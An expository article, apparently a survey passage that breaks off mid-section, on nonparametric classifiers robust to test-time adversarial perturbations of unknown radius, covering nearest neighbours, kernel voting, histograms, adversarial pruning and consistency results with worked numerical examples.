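# Robust classification when the strength of the attack is unknown: nonparametric methods, consistency and the cost in accuracy

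## Classifiers, attacks and two kinds of error

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to each input, such as spam or not spam to an email, or a type of road sign to a photograph. Robust classification is the study of classifiers that still give the right label after someone has deliberately altered the input. Machine learning builds classifiers from examples, and in the mid-2010s researchers found that very accurate image classifiers could fail on pictures with changes almost too small to see. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) gives the example of an attacker who slightly defaces a stop sign so that an autonomous vehicle takes it for a yield sign. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) lists later successful attacks on speaker recognition and on the detection of sentiment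 in text. Most methods for resisting such attacks require knowing in advance how much the attacker can change an input, which nobody knows in practice.

### Clean error and the Bayes classifier

The simplest setting has two labels, positive (+1) and negative (−1). Each input x is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. A learner receives n labelled points, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), drawn independently from one unknown distribution. It must produce a classifier f for new points from the same distribution. The same input may occur with either label, and the regression function η(x) is the probability that an input at x has the positive label. Together, η and the distribution of the inputs determine the distribution of labelled points.

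Clean error is the probability that f gives the wrong label to a new, unaltered input. At a given x, predicting +1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting −1 is wrong with probability η(x). The Bayes classifier minimizes clean error by choosing a label with the smallest probability of error at every x. It predicts +1 where η(x) is at least 1/2 and −1 elsewhere. Its clean error, called the Bayes error, is the average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over the inputs.

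*A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996), the standard textbook, illustrates this with a student who may pass or fail a course. The input x is the number of hours the student studies per week, and η(x) = x/(c + x) is the chance of a pass. If c = 10 and students' hours are spread evenly between 0 and 40, the Bayes classifier predicts a pass from 10 hours upwards, and its error is about 0.306. More data will not lower this error, because hours of study only partly determine the result.

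### An attacker at prediction time

An attack at prediction time happens after training and is a different problem from an attack that corrupts the training data. The attacker replaces an input x with any point x′ that satisfies ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, where r is the attack radius and the norm ‖·‖ measures distance. Under the Euclidean norm, the permitted points form a ball around x. The maximum norm limits the change to each coordinate separately, such as each pixel of an image. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the type of classifier, its parameters and all the training data, and the usual definitions include the same worst-case assumption.

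The robust error of f at r is the probability that an attack of this kind can succeed:

P( f(x′) ≠ Y for some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ r ),

where X is a random input and Y its true label. The label that counts is the one the input had before the attacker touched it. An input that f classifies correctly can therefore still be an error, if f gives the other label to some point within r. At r = 0 the robust error is the clean error. For larger r, as Zhang and colleagues note, it equals the clean error plus the probability that f is right about an input but changes its answer somewhere within reach.

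In the student example, suppose someone can alter the recorded hours by up to two. The attack can then make the classifier misjudge any student between 8 and 12 hours, since the altered record can fall on either side of the line at 10. These students make up a tenth of the population. The Bayes classifier already misjudged nearly half of them, so the attack raises the error by about 0.05, from 0.306 to 0.358.

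Robustness alone would be a poor goal, because a classifier that gives every input the same label is impossible to attack but mostly useless. Wang and colleagues therefore combined robustness with accuracy in a quantity they named astuteness, the share of inputs that f labels correctly throughout the region in which the attacker may move them. Astuteness equals one minus robust error. It is harder to measure than accuracy because a test set checks f only at the test points themselves. Measuring it requires either proving that no attack can succeed around each point or trying known attacks, which may give too high an estimate.

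### Classifiers that take a vote

A nonparametric method does not assume that the boundary between the labels has a particular form, such as a straight line. Three classical examples predict the label of x from the labels of training points near it. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier takes the majority label among the k training points closest to x. Kernel voting counts every training point xᵢ with weight K(‖x − xᵢ‖/h), where the kernel K is a fixed decreasing function and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A histogram classifier divides the space into cells, such as cubes of side h, and takes the majority label in the cell that contains x.

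Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, write nearest-neighbour, kernel and histogram classifiers in the same form. Each training point i, with label yᵢ, receives a weight wᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, and the weights at any x add up to 1. The classifier predicts +1 if the sum of wᵢ(x)yᵢ is positive and −1 otherwise. The weights may depend on the training inputs but not on their labels. For nearest neighbours, the weight is 1/k for the k closest points and 0 for the rest. For kernel voting, it is the point's kernel value divided by the sum of all the kernel values. For a histogram, it is 1/m for each of the m training points in the same cell as x and 0 for the rest.

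Five sample points on a line show how much the choice of weights can matter. The input to classify is x = 3.2. The table uses k = 3, the kernel K(u) = exp(−u²) with h = 1, and histogram cells of width 4 that start at 0.

| Training point | Label | Nearest-neighbour weight | Kernel weight | Histogram weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1/2 |
| 2 | +1 | 1/3 | 0.29 | 1/2 |
| 4 | −1 | 1/3 | 0.65 | 0 |
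| 5 | −1 | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 9 | +1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Weighted vote | | −0.33 | −0.40 | +1 |

Nearest neighbours and kernel voting predict −1. The histogram predicts +1 because a cell wall at 4 separates x from its closest training point. The first two classifiers change their prediction at 3, so an attacker needs to move x only slightly more than 0.2. To change the histogram's prediction, the attacker must move x to the wall, 0.8 away.

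### Consistency and its conditions

A learner is consistent if its expected clean error converges to the Bayes error as n grows, and universally consistent if this happens for every distribution. In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone gave the first proof that a universally consistent classifier exists. He showed that the k-nearest-neighbour classifier is universally consistent if k grows without limit and k/n goes to zero.

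The number of neighbours k must grow because the labels are noisy. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, take inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, with η(x) = 0.9 everywhere. The Bayes classifier always predicts +1 and errs with probability 0.1. With k = 1, the prediction is the label of one training point, which is negative with probability 0.1. The prediction therefore differs from the true label with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and a larger sample does not help, since the prediction still depends on a single noisy label. A majority among 100 neighbours would almost never be negative. Some excess error remains for any fixed k, and it disappears only if k grows without limit.

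The condition that k/n goes to zero keeps the vote local. By the law of large numbers, any small ball around x with positive probability p contains about pn training points when n is large. Since k/n goes to zero, k eventually falls below that number, and all k neighbours lie inside the ball. Their labels then reflect η close to x. If k = n instead, every input receives the majority label of the whole sample.

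Stone's theorem covers weighted votes in general, and its main conditions have the same two purposes. The total weight on training points beyond any fixed distance from x and the largest weight on any single point must both go to zero. Another, more technical condition limits how much influence a training point can have across all inputs. For histograms with cubic cells, and for kernel voting with a broad family of kernels, it is enough that h goes to zero while nhᵈ goes to infinity. The cells or neighbourhoods then shrink slowly enough that the number of training points inside them still grows.

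These conditions are sufficient for every distribution. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri state that the conditions for nearest neighbours are also necessary, but Devroye and colleagues point out that this is true only for some distributions. For example, if the labels have no noise, the clean error goes to zero even with k = 1.

### Why a consistent classifier can be easy to attack

Clean error is an average over naturally occurring inputs. A consistent classifier may be wrong at points scattered so thinly that a random input almost never lands on one. An attacker chooses the point deliberately and needs only one such point within distance r of the original input.

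An artificial rule in the textbook by Devroye and colleagues makes the gap between clean error and error under attack as wide as possible. It takes any consistent classifier and changes its output only at the training points, where it gives the opposite of the label in the sample. If the inputs have a density, a new input coincides with a training point with probability zero, so the clean error does not change. But in a region without label noise, an attacker can cause an error by moving an input onto a nearby training point. Once the sample is dense enough that nearly every input has a training point within distance r, nearly every attack succeeds.

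Ordinary nearest neighbours can fail in much the same way. Suppose again that η(x) = 0.9 on the interval, and that k grows without limit but so slowly that it is only 5 when n is a million. Five labels have a negative majority with probability 0.0086, so the clean error is about 0.107, close to the Bayes error of 0.1. If r = 0.01, about 20,000 training points lie within reach of a typical input, and they divide into 4,000 separate runs of five consecutive points. Each run is the set of five nearest neighbours of some position that the attacker could choose. About 34 of the runs will have a negative majority, and the chance that none has is negligible. The attack therefore succeeds on almost every input with a positive label. The tenth of inputs with a negative label are almost all misclassified too, because the classifier predicts +1 nearly everywhere, so the robust error is practically 1.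 The Bayes classifier always predicts +1 and has a robust error of 0.1 at every radius.

A larger sample makes the classifier easier to attack if k grows too slowly. About 2rn/k runs are within reach, and each is wholly negative with probability 0.1^k, so the expected number of bad runs increases without limit whenever k grows more slowly than log n. Wang and colleagues proved that for fixed k, under mild regularity conditions, the distance from x to the nearest point with a different prediction shrinks to zero wherever η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Nearest neighbours can still converge under attack, but k must grow faster than log n because the vote has to be correct at every point of a region at once.

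### The missing radius

All of this assumes that r is known, and so does standard robust training. The most common method, adversarial training, searches within r of each training input for the point that the current classifier handles worst, then fits the classifier to those points. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri observe that practitioners typically fix r before training. But no one can tell from a sample of unaltered inputs what a future attacker will be able to do. If the chosen r is too large, the regions to protect around positive and negative inputs overlap, and the classifier loses accuracy on one or the other. If it is too small, inputs far from any opposite label get less protection than the classifier could have given them without losing accuracy.

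When the learner doesn't know the attack strength r, the problem is to determine which classifier it should aim for, whether it can find that classifier from a sample, how quickly its error falls as the sample grows, and how much clean accuracy it has to give up.

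## What it means to adapt to an unknown attack level

Not knowing the attack radius r matters because the classifier with the lowest robust error can change with r. Researchers call methods with quite different aims "adaptive". Some don't need r, while others take r as an input and adapt to something else. A small example with exact answers helps show the differences.

### An example in which the best classifier changes

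Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and η(x) = x. Labels are almost always negative near 0, almost always positive near 1, and equally likely to be either at 1/2. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 when x is at least 1/2, and its clean error is 1/4.

A threshold classifier predicts +1 from some point t upwards and −1 below it. If t is at least r away from both ends of the interval, its robust error has three parts. As in the student example, every input within r of the threshold counts as an error, and these inputs have probability 2r. Below t − r the classifier errs only on positive inputs, which adds (t − r)²/2. Above t + r it errs only on negative inputs, which adds (1 − t − r)²/2. The sum simplifies to

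1/4 + r + r² + (t − 1/2)².

The best of these thresholds is therefore 1/2, with a robust error of 1/4 + r + r². A constant classifier is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is 1/2 at every radius. The two errors are equal when r² + r = 1/4, which gives r = (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.207. The threshold is better below that radius, but above it the constant classifier is better because the attacker can push so many inputs across the threshold from both sides.

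More complicated classifiers do not improve on these two. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives a procedure for finding the best robust classifiers on a line. Suppose an optimal classifier changes from −1 to +1 at a point a. Moving a slightly to the right protects some negative inputs near a − r and exposes some positive inputs near a + r. At an optimum the two effects cancel, so the density of negative inputs at a − r, which is 1 − a + r, must equal the density of positive inputs at a + r, which is a + r. The only solution is a = 1/2. A change from +1 to −1 also balances only at 1/2, but there the robust error is at a local maximum. That leaves the threshold at 1/2 and the two constant classifiers. Frank's results also imply that only the threshold is optimal when r is below 0.207, and only the constants when r is above it, apart from trivial differences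 such as the label of the boundary point.

### Four aims

The most literal aim is to train one classifier that does well at the true radius without knowing that radius. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) assumes that the learner knows a family of candidates that includes the true radius. The learner also needs either a guarantee that some classifier in its class has zero robust error at the true radius (the realizable case) or access to an attack oracle. Given a classifier and an input, an attack oracle returns a successful permitted attack or confirms that there is none. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) had earlier used such an oracle without assuming a known family, in order to allow for permitted changes as hard to write down as "images that are indistinguishable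 to the human eye".

A different aim is a procedure that accepts any r and returns a good classifier for that r. The regret of a classifier at r is its robust error minus the least possible robust error at r. If f_r is the classifier that the procedure returns for r, the goal is a small value of

sup over r of [ regret of f_r at r ].

In the example, the rule "use the threshold at 1/2 if r is below 0.207, and a constant otherwise" has zero regret at every radius, although neither classifier does alone. *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Dohmatob, 2024) proves a guarantee of this form for classifiers with a flat boundary, measuring regret against the best classifier of that kind. With n training points in d dimensions, and under a mild condition on the data, the regret is at most of order √(d log n / n) at all radii at once. But the method needs r as an input to produce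 a classifier.

Clean samples are enough for this second task because robust error at a given r is a probability under the clean distribution. For a classifier with a flat boundary, it is the probability that an input lies on the wrong side of the boundary or within r of it. A learner can estimate robust error at every r by measuring the distances from its sample points to the boundary, but it cannot estimate which r the attacker will use.

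Other papers choose the radius from the data, separately at each input. Some variation is hard to avoid because, as *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* points out, only a constant classifier keeps every possible input at least a fixed distance from its boundary. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, define "adaptive robustness" by comparison with the Bayes classifier. A classifier should label x correctly and keep its label constant on any ball around x where the Bayes classifier's label is constant. In the example, an input at 0.9 should be protected up to a distance of 0.4, and an input at 0.55 only up to 0.05. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use a related definition of local regions and show that nearest neighbours can satisfy it in the limit. Their method needs a suitable k but no radius.

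This changes the goal without solving the original problem. In the example, the threshold at 1/2 is ideal by the local standard, whatever the attacker can do. But if the attacker can move inputs by 0.3, the threshold's robust error is still 0.64, compared with 0.50 for a constant classifier.

In nonparametric statistics, "adaptive" usually refers to unknown smoothness, meaning how abruptly η can change from one input to the next. Smoothness determines how wide an area a local vote should average over. Zhang and colleagues' classifier, ALPHA, adapts in this sense. It fits candidates with different amounts of averaging to one part of the sample and picks the one with the lowest robust error on the rest. Computing robust error requires a radius r, so ALPHA takes r as an input.

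In regression, where the learner predicts a number, an estimator can adapt to unknown smoothness and unknown r at once. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, construct one that comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate of error. A good enough local estimate of one function is sufficient, and that function is the same for every r. In classification, the target may change with r, as it does at r = 0.207.

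### Why clean samples cannot reveal the radius

For the first aim, we assume the learner knows that the true radius is either 0.1 or 0.3. The table gives the robust errors of three classifiers in the example, with the regret in brackets.

| Classifier | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 1/2 | 0.36 (0) | 0.64 (0.14) |
| Constant | 0.50 (0.14) | 0.50 (0) |
| Threshold at 0.169 | 0.47 (0.11) | 0.61 (0.11) |

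The attacker acts only after training, so the training sample has the same distribution whichever radius is true. A learner given only the sample must therefore treat the two cases identically. The threshold at 1/2 has a regret of 0.14 when r = 0.3, and a constant classifier has the same regret when r = 0.1. More data cannot reduce these regrets, because the figures in the table already assume that the distribution is known exactly.

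Compromises help only a little. For a threshold t between 0.1 and 0.3, the regret at r = 0.1 is (1/2 − t)². At r = 0.3 the attacker can reach every input below t + 0.3, and the regret is (t + 0.3)²/2. Both regrets are about 0.11 at t ≈ 0.169. This threshold and its mirror image at 0.831 minimize the larger of the two regrets. The learner could also toss a coin to choose between the threshold at 1/2 and a constant classifier. Its expected regret would then be 0.07 at each radius, but either classifier would still be 0.14 worse than the best one at one of the two radii.

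Lechner and colleagues state that whenever the candidate attacks have incompatible optimal classifiers, no learner can succeed on all of them from samples alone, even if there are only a few candidates.

The conflict can be worse between different types of attack than between different radii. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) constructs an artificial distribution with two attackers, one that makes small changes to every coordinate and one that makes spatial changes, such as shifting an image by up to three pixels. For each attacker there is a classifier with a robust error below 10%, but the paper estimates that any single classifier has an average robust error of at least about 0.425 against the two. This cannot happen with two radii under the same norm. An attacker with the larger radius can do everything that one with the smaller radius can, so a classifier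 with a robust error below 10% at the larger radius is also below 10% at the smaller. Two radii conflict badly only if even the best classifier does poorly at the larger one, as in the example, where the lowest possible error at r = 0.3 is 0.50.

### When one classifier is good enough

Not knowing r does no harm if the same classifier is optimal at every candidate radius. In the example, a learner who knows only that r is below 0.207 can use the threshold at 1/2, which is optimal for all such r. The same holds for two bell-shaped classes on a line with equal spread and equal probability. Frank shows that the midpoint between their means is the best threshold at every radius up to half the distance between the means, and that a constant classifier is optimal beyond that.

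The optimal classifier can also change with the attack radius r without much effect on robust error. In another of Frank's examples, inputs lie between −1 and 1, with density (1 − x)/3 for positive ones and (1 + x)/6 for negative ones. The best classifier predicts +1 below (1 + r)/3, so its boundary moves with r until r ≈ 0.225, where a constant classifier becomes best. But the robust error is nearly flat around its minimum. At r = 0.2, the best boundary is 0.4, with a robust error of 0.320, while the Bayes boundary of 1/3 has a robust error of 0.321. No learner can be exactly optimal at two of these radii from samples alone, but using the Bayes boundary here adds only about a tenth of a percentage point of error. The serious losses come from misjudging whether r is above or below 0.225.

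Chowdhury and Urner give a general condition under which the Bayes classifier is close to optimal. Their margin rate, Φ(r), is the probability that a random input lies within r of a point that the Bayes classifier labels differently. Points outside the data's support take the label of the nearest supported region. The Bayes classifier's regret at r is at most Φ(r), because its robust error exceeds its clean error by at most Φ(r), and its clean error is the lowest possible value for any classifier's clean or robust error. Since Φ(r) shrinks as r does, if the radius is known to be at most R, the Bayes classifier's regret is at most Φ(R), whatever the true r is.

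If the two classes are far enough apart that Φ(R) = 0, the Bayes classifier is optimal at every radius up to R. In the uniform example, though, Φ(r) = 2r and the bound is loose. At r = 0.1, it allows a regret of 0.2, but the actual regret is zero. Even when the classes are well separated, a radius slightly too large can make the robust optimum disagree with the Bayes classifier on half of all inputs, as Chowdhury and Urner show by constructing such a distribution.

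Realizability helps for a similar reason. A classifier with zero robust error at the true radius also has zero robust error at every smaller radius, so it is optimal for every candidate radius up to the true one.

When the candidates conflict, the learner needs information from outside the sample, but sometimes a single query to an attack oracle is enough. In the uniform example, the learner could submit the threshold at 1/2 and the input 0.7, which an attacker must move by 0.2 to change its label. If r = 0.3, the oracle returns a successful attack, and the learner should use a constant. If r = 0.1, the oracle reports that no attack succeeds, and the learner should keep the threshold.

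## The best classifier for one known radius, and how nearest neighbours reach it

When the radius r is known, the learner has a fixed target, the classifier with the lowest robust error at that radius. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call this the r-optimal classifier in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. They describe it geometrically, and with almost no change their description also gives a way to clean training data.

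### Two regions kept 2r apart

Take any classifier f. Let S₊ be the set of inputs around which f predicts +1 at every point within r, and let S₋ be the corresponding set for −1. These sets must be at least 2r apart. If a point of S₊ and a point of S₋ were closer than that, their midpoint would lie within r of both, and f would have to give it both labels. The astuteness of f is

P( X in S₊ and Y = +1 ) + P( X in S₋ and Y = −1 ).

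Finding the best classifier therefore means choosing two sets, at least 2r apart, that maximize this sum. The r-optimal classifier predicts +1 within r of the best S₊ and −1 within r of the best S₋. Its predictions elsewhere do not affect its astuteness. At r = 0 the sets only have to be disjoint, and the solution is the Bayes classifier.

In the earlier example with η(x) = x, when the radius r is below 0.207, the best sets are the inputs up to 1/2 − r and the inputs from 1/2 + r. Every input in the strip of width 2r between them counts as an error. When r is above 0.207, a constant classifier is best, so one set covers the whole interval and the other is empty.

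Unlike the Bayes classifier, the r-optimal classifier cannot choose the label of each input separately, because wherever the label changes, an attacker can push inputs within r of the boundary across it. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example in which the two classifiers differ greatly. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and η follows a sine wave between 0 and 1, with the more likely label changing every r/4. The Bayes classifier follows every change, so an attacker can always move an input to a point with the other label. With r = 0.1, its clean error is only about 0.18, but its robust error is 1, compared with 0.5 for a constant classifier.

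### How many neighbours a robust vote needs

Ordinary nearest neighbours converge to the Bayes classifier, so at best they are robust where the Bayes classifier is. Wang and colleagues worked out how this depends on k. A constant k fails wherever the labels are noisy, but it is enough where they are not. If η = 1 throughout a region that extends somewhat beyond distance r from x, all k nearest neighbours of every point within r of x are positive once the sample is dense enough.

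For noisy labels, they proved that the vote becomes robust if k is at least of order √(dn log n), where d is the number of dimensions. The result covers inputs x that lie well inside one class, meaning that at every point the attacker can reach from x, the nearest training points come from an area where η is above 1/2 + Δ, for some small margin Δ (or below 1/2 − Δ, for the negative class). The expected vote is then right at all these points, and the actual vote can be wrong only through chance variation in the labels. When k exceeds a constant times √(dn log n)/Δ, with high probability the average label is close to its expected value simultaneously in all balls that hold k training points. The vote is therefore right everywhere within r of x. As n grows, Δ and k/n can both shrink to zero, and under mild continuity conditions the inputs covered by the result fill the region where the Bayes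 classifier is robust.

For 10,000 training points in 10 dimensions, √(dn log n) is about 960 neighbours, before applying the constant and dividing by Δ. Wang and colleagues thought such values were too high for practice and left open whether they are necessary. In 2021, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri showed that, for a closely related goal, it is enough for k to grow faster than log n while k/n goes to zero.

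### Robust 1-nearest neighbour

A single neighbour can also work if the training set contains no stray labels. Wang and colleagues proposed cleaning it as follows:

1. For each training point, find the share of positive labels among its k nearest training points, with k = 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ², where δ is the permitted chance of failure. If the share is within Δ of 1/2, the point gets no confident label. Otherwise its confident label is the majority label.
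2. Mark the point if its own label agrees with its confident label and every training point within r has that same confident label.
3. Keep all marked points, and add as many of the others as possible without leaving two opposite labels within r of each other.
4. Classify new inputs by the nearest point that remains.

Two marked points with opposite labels cannot be within r of each other, because each would need both confident labels. The confidence test can be strict. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1, which for 2,000 training points requires more than 95% of 157 neighbours to agree.

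They state that the resulting classifier is robust to nearly r in dense areas well inside one class. That radius looks too large by a factor of two. The rule keeps points with opposite labels only r apart, and the boundary of a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier runs midway between them. This separation therefore guarantees robustness only up to r/2, and guaranteeing it up to r would require a separation of 2r.

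The 2018 experiments covered two interleaved half-moons in the plane, handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, and the age of abalone (a sea snail) predicted from seven measurements. When the attacker knew the classifier, the cleaned version beat both ordinary 1-nearest neighbour and versions trained on attacked examples at every radius on the half-moons and the abalone. On the digits, it was slightly less accurate at small radii and more accurate at large ones. The direct attack was a heuristic that pushed an input along the line through its nearest training point of the other class, so a stronger attack could have reduced accuracy further.

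### Adversarial pruning

Yang and colleagues dropped the confidence test and widened the gap between points with opposite labels. Their method, adversarial pruning, removes as few training points as possible so that any two remaining points with opposite labels are at least 2r apart. Any nonparametric classifier can then learn from the remaining points. 1-nearest neighbour gives each remaining point's label to every position less than r from it, because that position is more than r from every remaining point with the other label. Adversarial pruning solves the r-optimal problem with the sample in place of the true distribution, since it keeps as many training points as possible while separating the two labels by at least 2r.

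Finding the points to remove is a problem about graphs. Draw a line between any two training points that have opposite labels and are at most 2r apart, and call each such pair a conflict. The task is to delete the fewest points so that no conflict remains, which graph theorists call finding a minimum vertex cover. Take six points on a line, with r = 1:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
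| Label | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The conflicts are 1–2, 2–3, 6–7 and 7–8. The points at 3 and 6 also have opposite labels, but at a distance of 3 they are too far apart to conflict. At least two points must be removed, because the conflicts 1–2 and 7–8 share no point. Removing 2 and 7 is enough to end all four conflicts. Before pruning, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier changes its prediction at 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 7.5. After pruning, it changes only at 4.5.

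The same reasoning gives an efficient algorithm for two classes. Every conflict joins a positive point to a negative one, so by a classical theorem the smallest number of points that must be removed equals the largest number of conflicts with no point in common. A standard matching algorithm finds these conflicts, and from them the points to remove, in time of order m√n for n points and m conflicts. With three or more classes the problem is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known or expected. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) argues that the problem is hard by translating a known hard problem, on graphs where every vertex has three neighbours, into pruning. A greedy method still separates the classes and removes at most twice as many points as necessary.

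No classifier can be astute at both ends of a conflict, so none can be astute on a larger share of the sample than pruning keeps. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) uses two-class conflict graphs to bound cross-entropy loss from below, and finds a gap between that bound and the losses that several robust training methods reach. For more than two classes, *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) also records groups of three or more inputs that an attacker can move to a common point. It allows classifiers to give probabilities instead of definite labels, so it can compute the lowest possible error with a linear program.

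In 2020, Yang and colleagues published tests of pruning on nine two-class datasets. They scaled all features to run from 0 to 1, pruned at r = 0.3 under the maximum norm, and trained nearest neighbours with k = 1 and k = 3, decision trees and random forests (which combine many trees). They measured the average distance an attack had to move an input to change its label, over 100 test inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly. For k = 1 they could compute this distance exactly. Each training point has a cell of inputs closer to it than to any other training point, and the best attack moves the input to the nearest cell with the other label.

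Pruning increased the average distance for all four classifiers on all nine datasets. For k = 1, the increase ranged from a factor of 1.19 on pictures of dresses and sandals to a factor of 4.69 on medical records of diabetes. Adding attacked examples to the training data, instead of pruning it, made 1-nearest neighbour easier to attack on eight of the nine datasets. The robust 1-nearest-neighbour rule tied with pruning on four datasets and did worse on five. Both are still used as baselines, for instance in the 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

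These ratios don't reflect lost accuracy, because they are computed only from inputs that the classifier gets right. On the diabetes data, which gave the largest improvement, the pruned 1-nearest-neighbour classifier was right on 66% of test inputs, about the same as always predicting the more common label.

### Which methods converge to the r-optimal classifier

Yang and colleagues did not prove that training on pruned data leads to the r-optimal classifier, but Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri did in their 2020 paper. They call a learner r-consistent if, as the sample grows, its astuteness at any radius slightly below r comes as close as desired to the best possible astuteness at r, or exceeds it, with probability approaching one. The definition uses a slightly smaller radius because classes may be exactly 2r apart, and a finite sample cannot locate the boundary between them exactly.

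In the simplest case, positive and negative inputs lie in regions more than 2r apart, so the labels have no noise and the r-optimal classifier has zero robust error. A weighted vote is r-consistent on such data if the weight it gives to distant training points vanishes even under attack. For any distances a < b, suppose the attacker moves a random input by up to a, to the place where training points more than b away have the greatest total weight. The average of this weight must go to zero as n grows. Stone's theorem has a similar condition, but only at the unaltered input.

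Locality is enough because there is a gap between the classes. If an attacker moves a positive input by slightly less than r, every negative training point is still more than r away. Once points more than r away have less than a third of the weight, the vote is positive.

Nearest neighbours meet the condition whenever k/n goes to zero, even with k = 1. Kernel voting meets it if h goes to zero and the kernel falls fast enough that, for every c > 1, K(cu)/K(u) goes to zero as u grows. The Gaussian kernel exp(−u²) falls fast enough.

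A kernel with a heavier tail can fail, as a variant of one of their examples shows. Suppose a tenth of inputs are at −1 with negative labels, the rest are at 1 with positive labels, and r = 0.6. Under the kernel 1/(1 + u²), an unaltered input at −1 gets the right label once h is small. If the attacker moves it to −0.4, the negative points are 0.6 away and the positive points 1.4 away. For small h, each negative point has only about (1.4/0.6)² ≈ 5.4 times the weight of a positive one. There are nine times as many positive points, so their total weight is greater and the attack succeeds.

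Histograms can fail too, although they are consistent for clean error. The version that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri study keeps halving any cell with too many training points and predicts the negative label, −1, in empty cells. Suppose the inputs are half positive, spread evenly from 0 to 0.25, and half negative, spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 stays empty however large the sample is. With r = 0.1, an attacker can push any positive input that lies above 0.15 into that cell, so the histogram's robust error is 0.2, although another classifier could achieve zero.

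When classes overlap, pruning at r restores the gap between them by keeping the largest set of training points in which opposite labels are at least 2r apart. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that pruning followed by nearest neighbours with k/n going to zero, or by kernel voting with the same fast-falling kernels, is r-consistent for every distribution. The training points at which the r-optimal classifier is astute also have opposite labels at least 2r apart (up to ties at exactly 2r), so the pruned set has at least as many points. A local vote is then astute at nearly all the points in the pruned set. In a large sample, the share of training points at which the vote is astute carries over to new inputs, with a slightly smaller radius.

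One neighbour is therefore enough even when labels are noisy. In the earlier example with η(x) = 0.9 everywhere, a vote among five neighbours had a robust error of almost 1. In a large sample, every negative point conflicts with many positive ones, and removing all the negatives resolves these conflicts with the fewest deletions. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier then predicts +1 everywhere and has a robust error of 0.1, the lowest possible.

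Simulations on the half-moons agreed with the theory. Without noise, the astuteness of 1-nearest neighbour at r = 0.1 approached 1 as the sample grew. The histogram's approached 0.5, because more positive inputs have an empty cell within the attack radius as the cells shrink. On noisy half-moons, after pruning at radius 0.1 and under attacks of radius 0.09, 1-nearest neighbour reached about 0.8 and the histogram about 0.7.

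### Pruning with the wrong radius

All these guarantees assume that the learner prunes at the right r. In the example with six points, r = 2 adds a conflict between 3 and 6, so the learner must remove three points. Two of the four ways to choose them leave points of only one label, which produces a constant classifier. At r = 0.4 there are no conflicts, so the learner keeps the stray points at 2 and 7. An attacker can then change the label of an input at 3 by moving it 0.5, compared with 1.5 after pruning at r = 1.

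The experiments by Yang and colleagues show both effects. The table gives their results for 1-nearest neighbour on three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Pruning radius | Training points kept | Clean accuracy | Average distance to a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | none | 2,000 | 0.920 | 0.058 |
| | 0.1 | 1,702 | 0.915 | 0.151 |
| | 0.3 | 1,144 | 0.840 | 0.161 |
| | 0.5 | 1,004 | 0.480 | not reported |
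| Digits 1 and 7 | none | 13,007 | 0.975 | 0.070 |
| | 0.1 | 13,004 | 0.975 | 0.072 |
| | 0.3 | 11,128 | 0.965 | 0.097 |
| | 0.5 | 6,783 | 0.810 | 0.118 |
| Diabetes | none | 568 | 0.695 | 0.035 |
| | 0.1 | 535 | 0.700 | 0.035 |
| | 0.3 | 379 | 0.660 | 0.164 |
| | 0.5 | 370 | 0.660 | 0.375 |

On the half-moons, pruning at 0.1 gives most of the gain in robustness with almost no loss of accuracy, and pruning at 0.5 ruins the classifier. On the digits, pruning at 0.1 removes three points and changes almost nothing, while pruning at 0.3 increases the distance by more than a third and lowers accuracy by one percentage point. Yang and colleagues chose 0.3 for all nine datasets as a compromise.

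A single radius may not suit every region of a dataset. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) point out that the same r can be too large where the classes nearly touch and too small where they are far apart.

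## Letting the data decide how robust each point should be

In 2021, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri and, independently, Chowdhury and Urner proposed replacing the single attack radius r with a region around each input whose size depends on the data. Their ideal classifiers are almost the same, but the two pairs measure robustness over different regions.

### The case against a single radius

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe two positive clusters and a negative cluster that is close to one of them and far from the other. In a one-dimensional version, a third of the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and labeled positive, a third between 1.2 and 2.2 and labeled negative, and a third between 6 and 7 and labeled positive.

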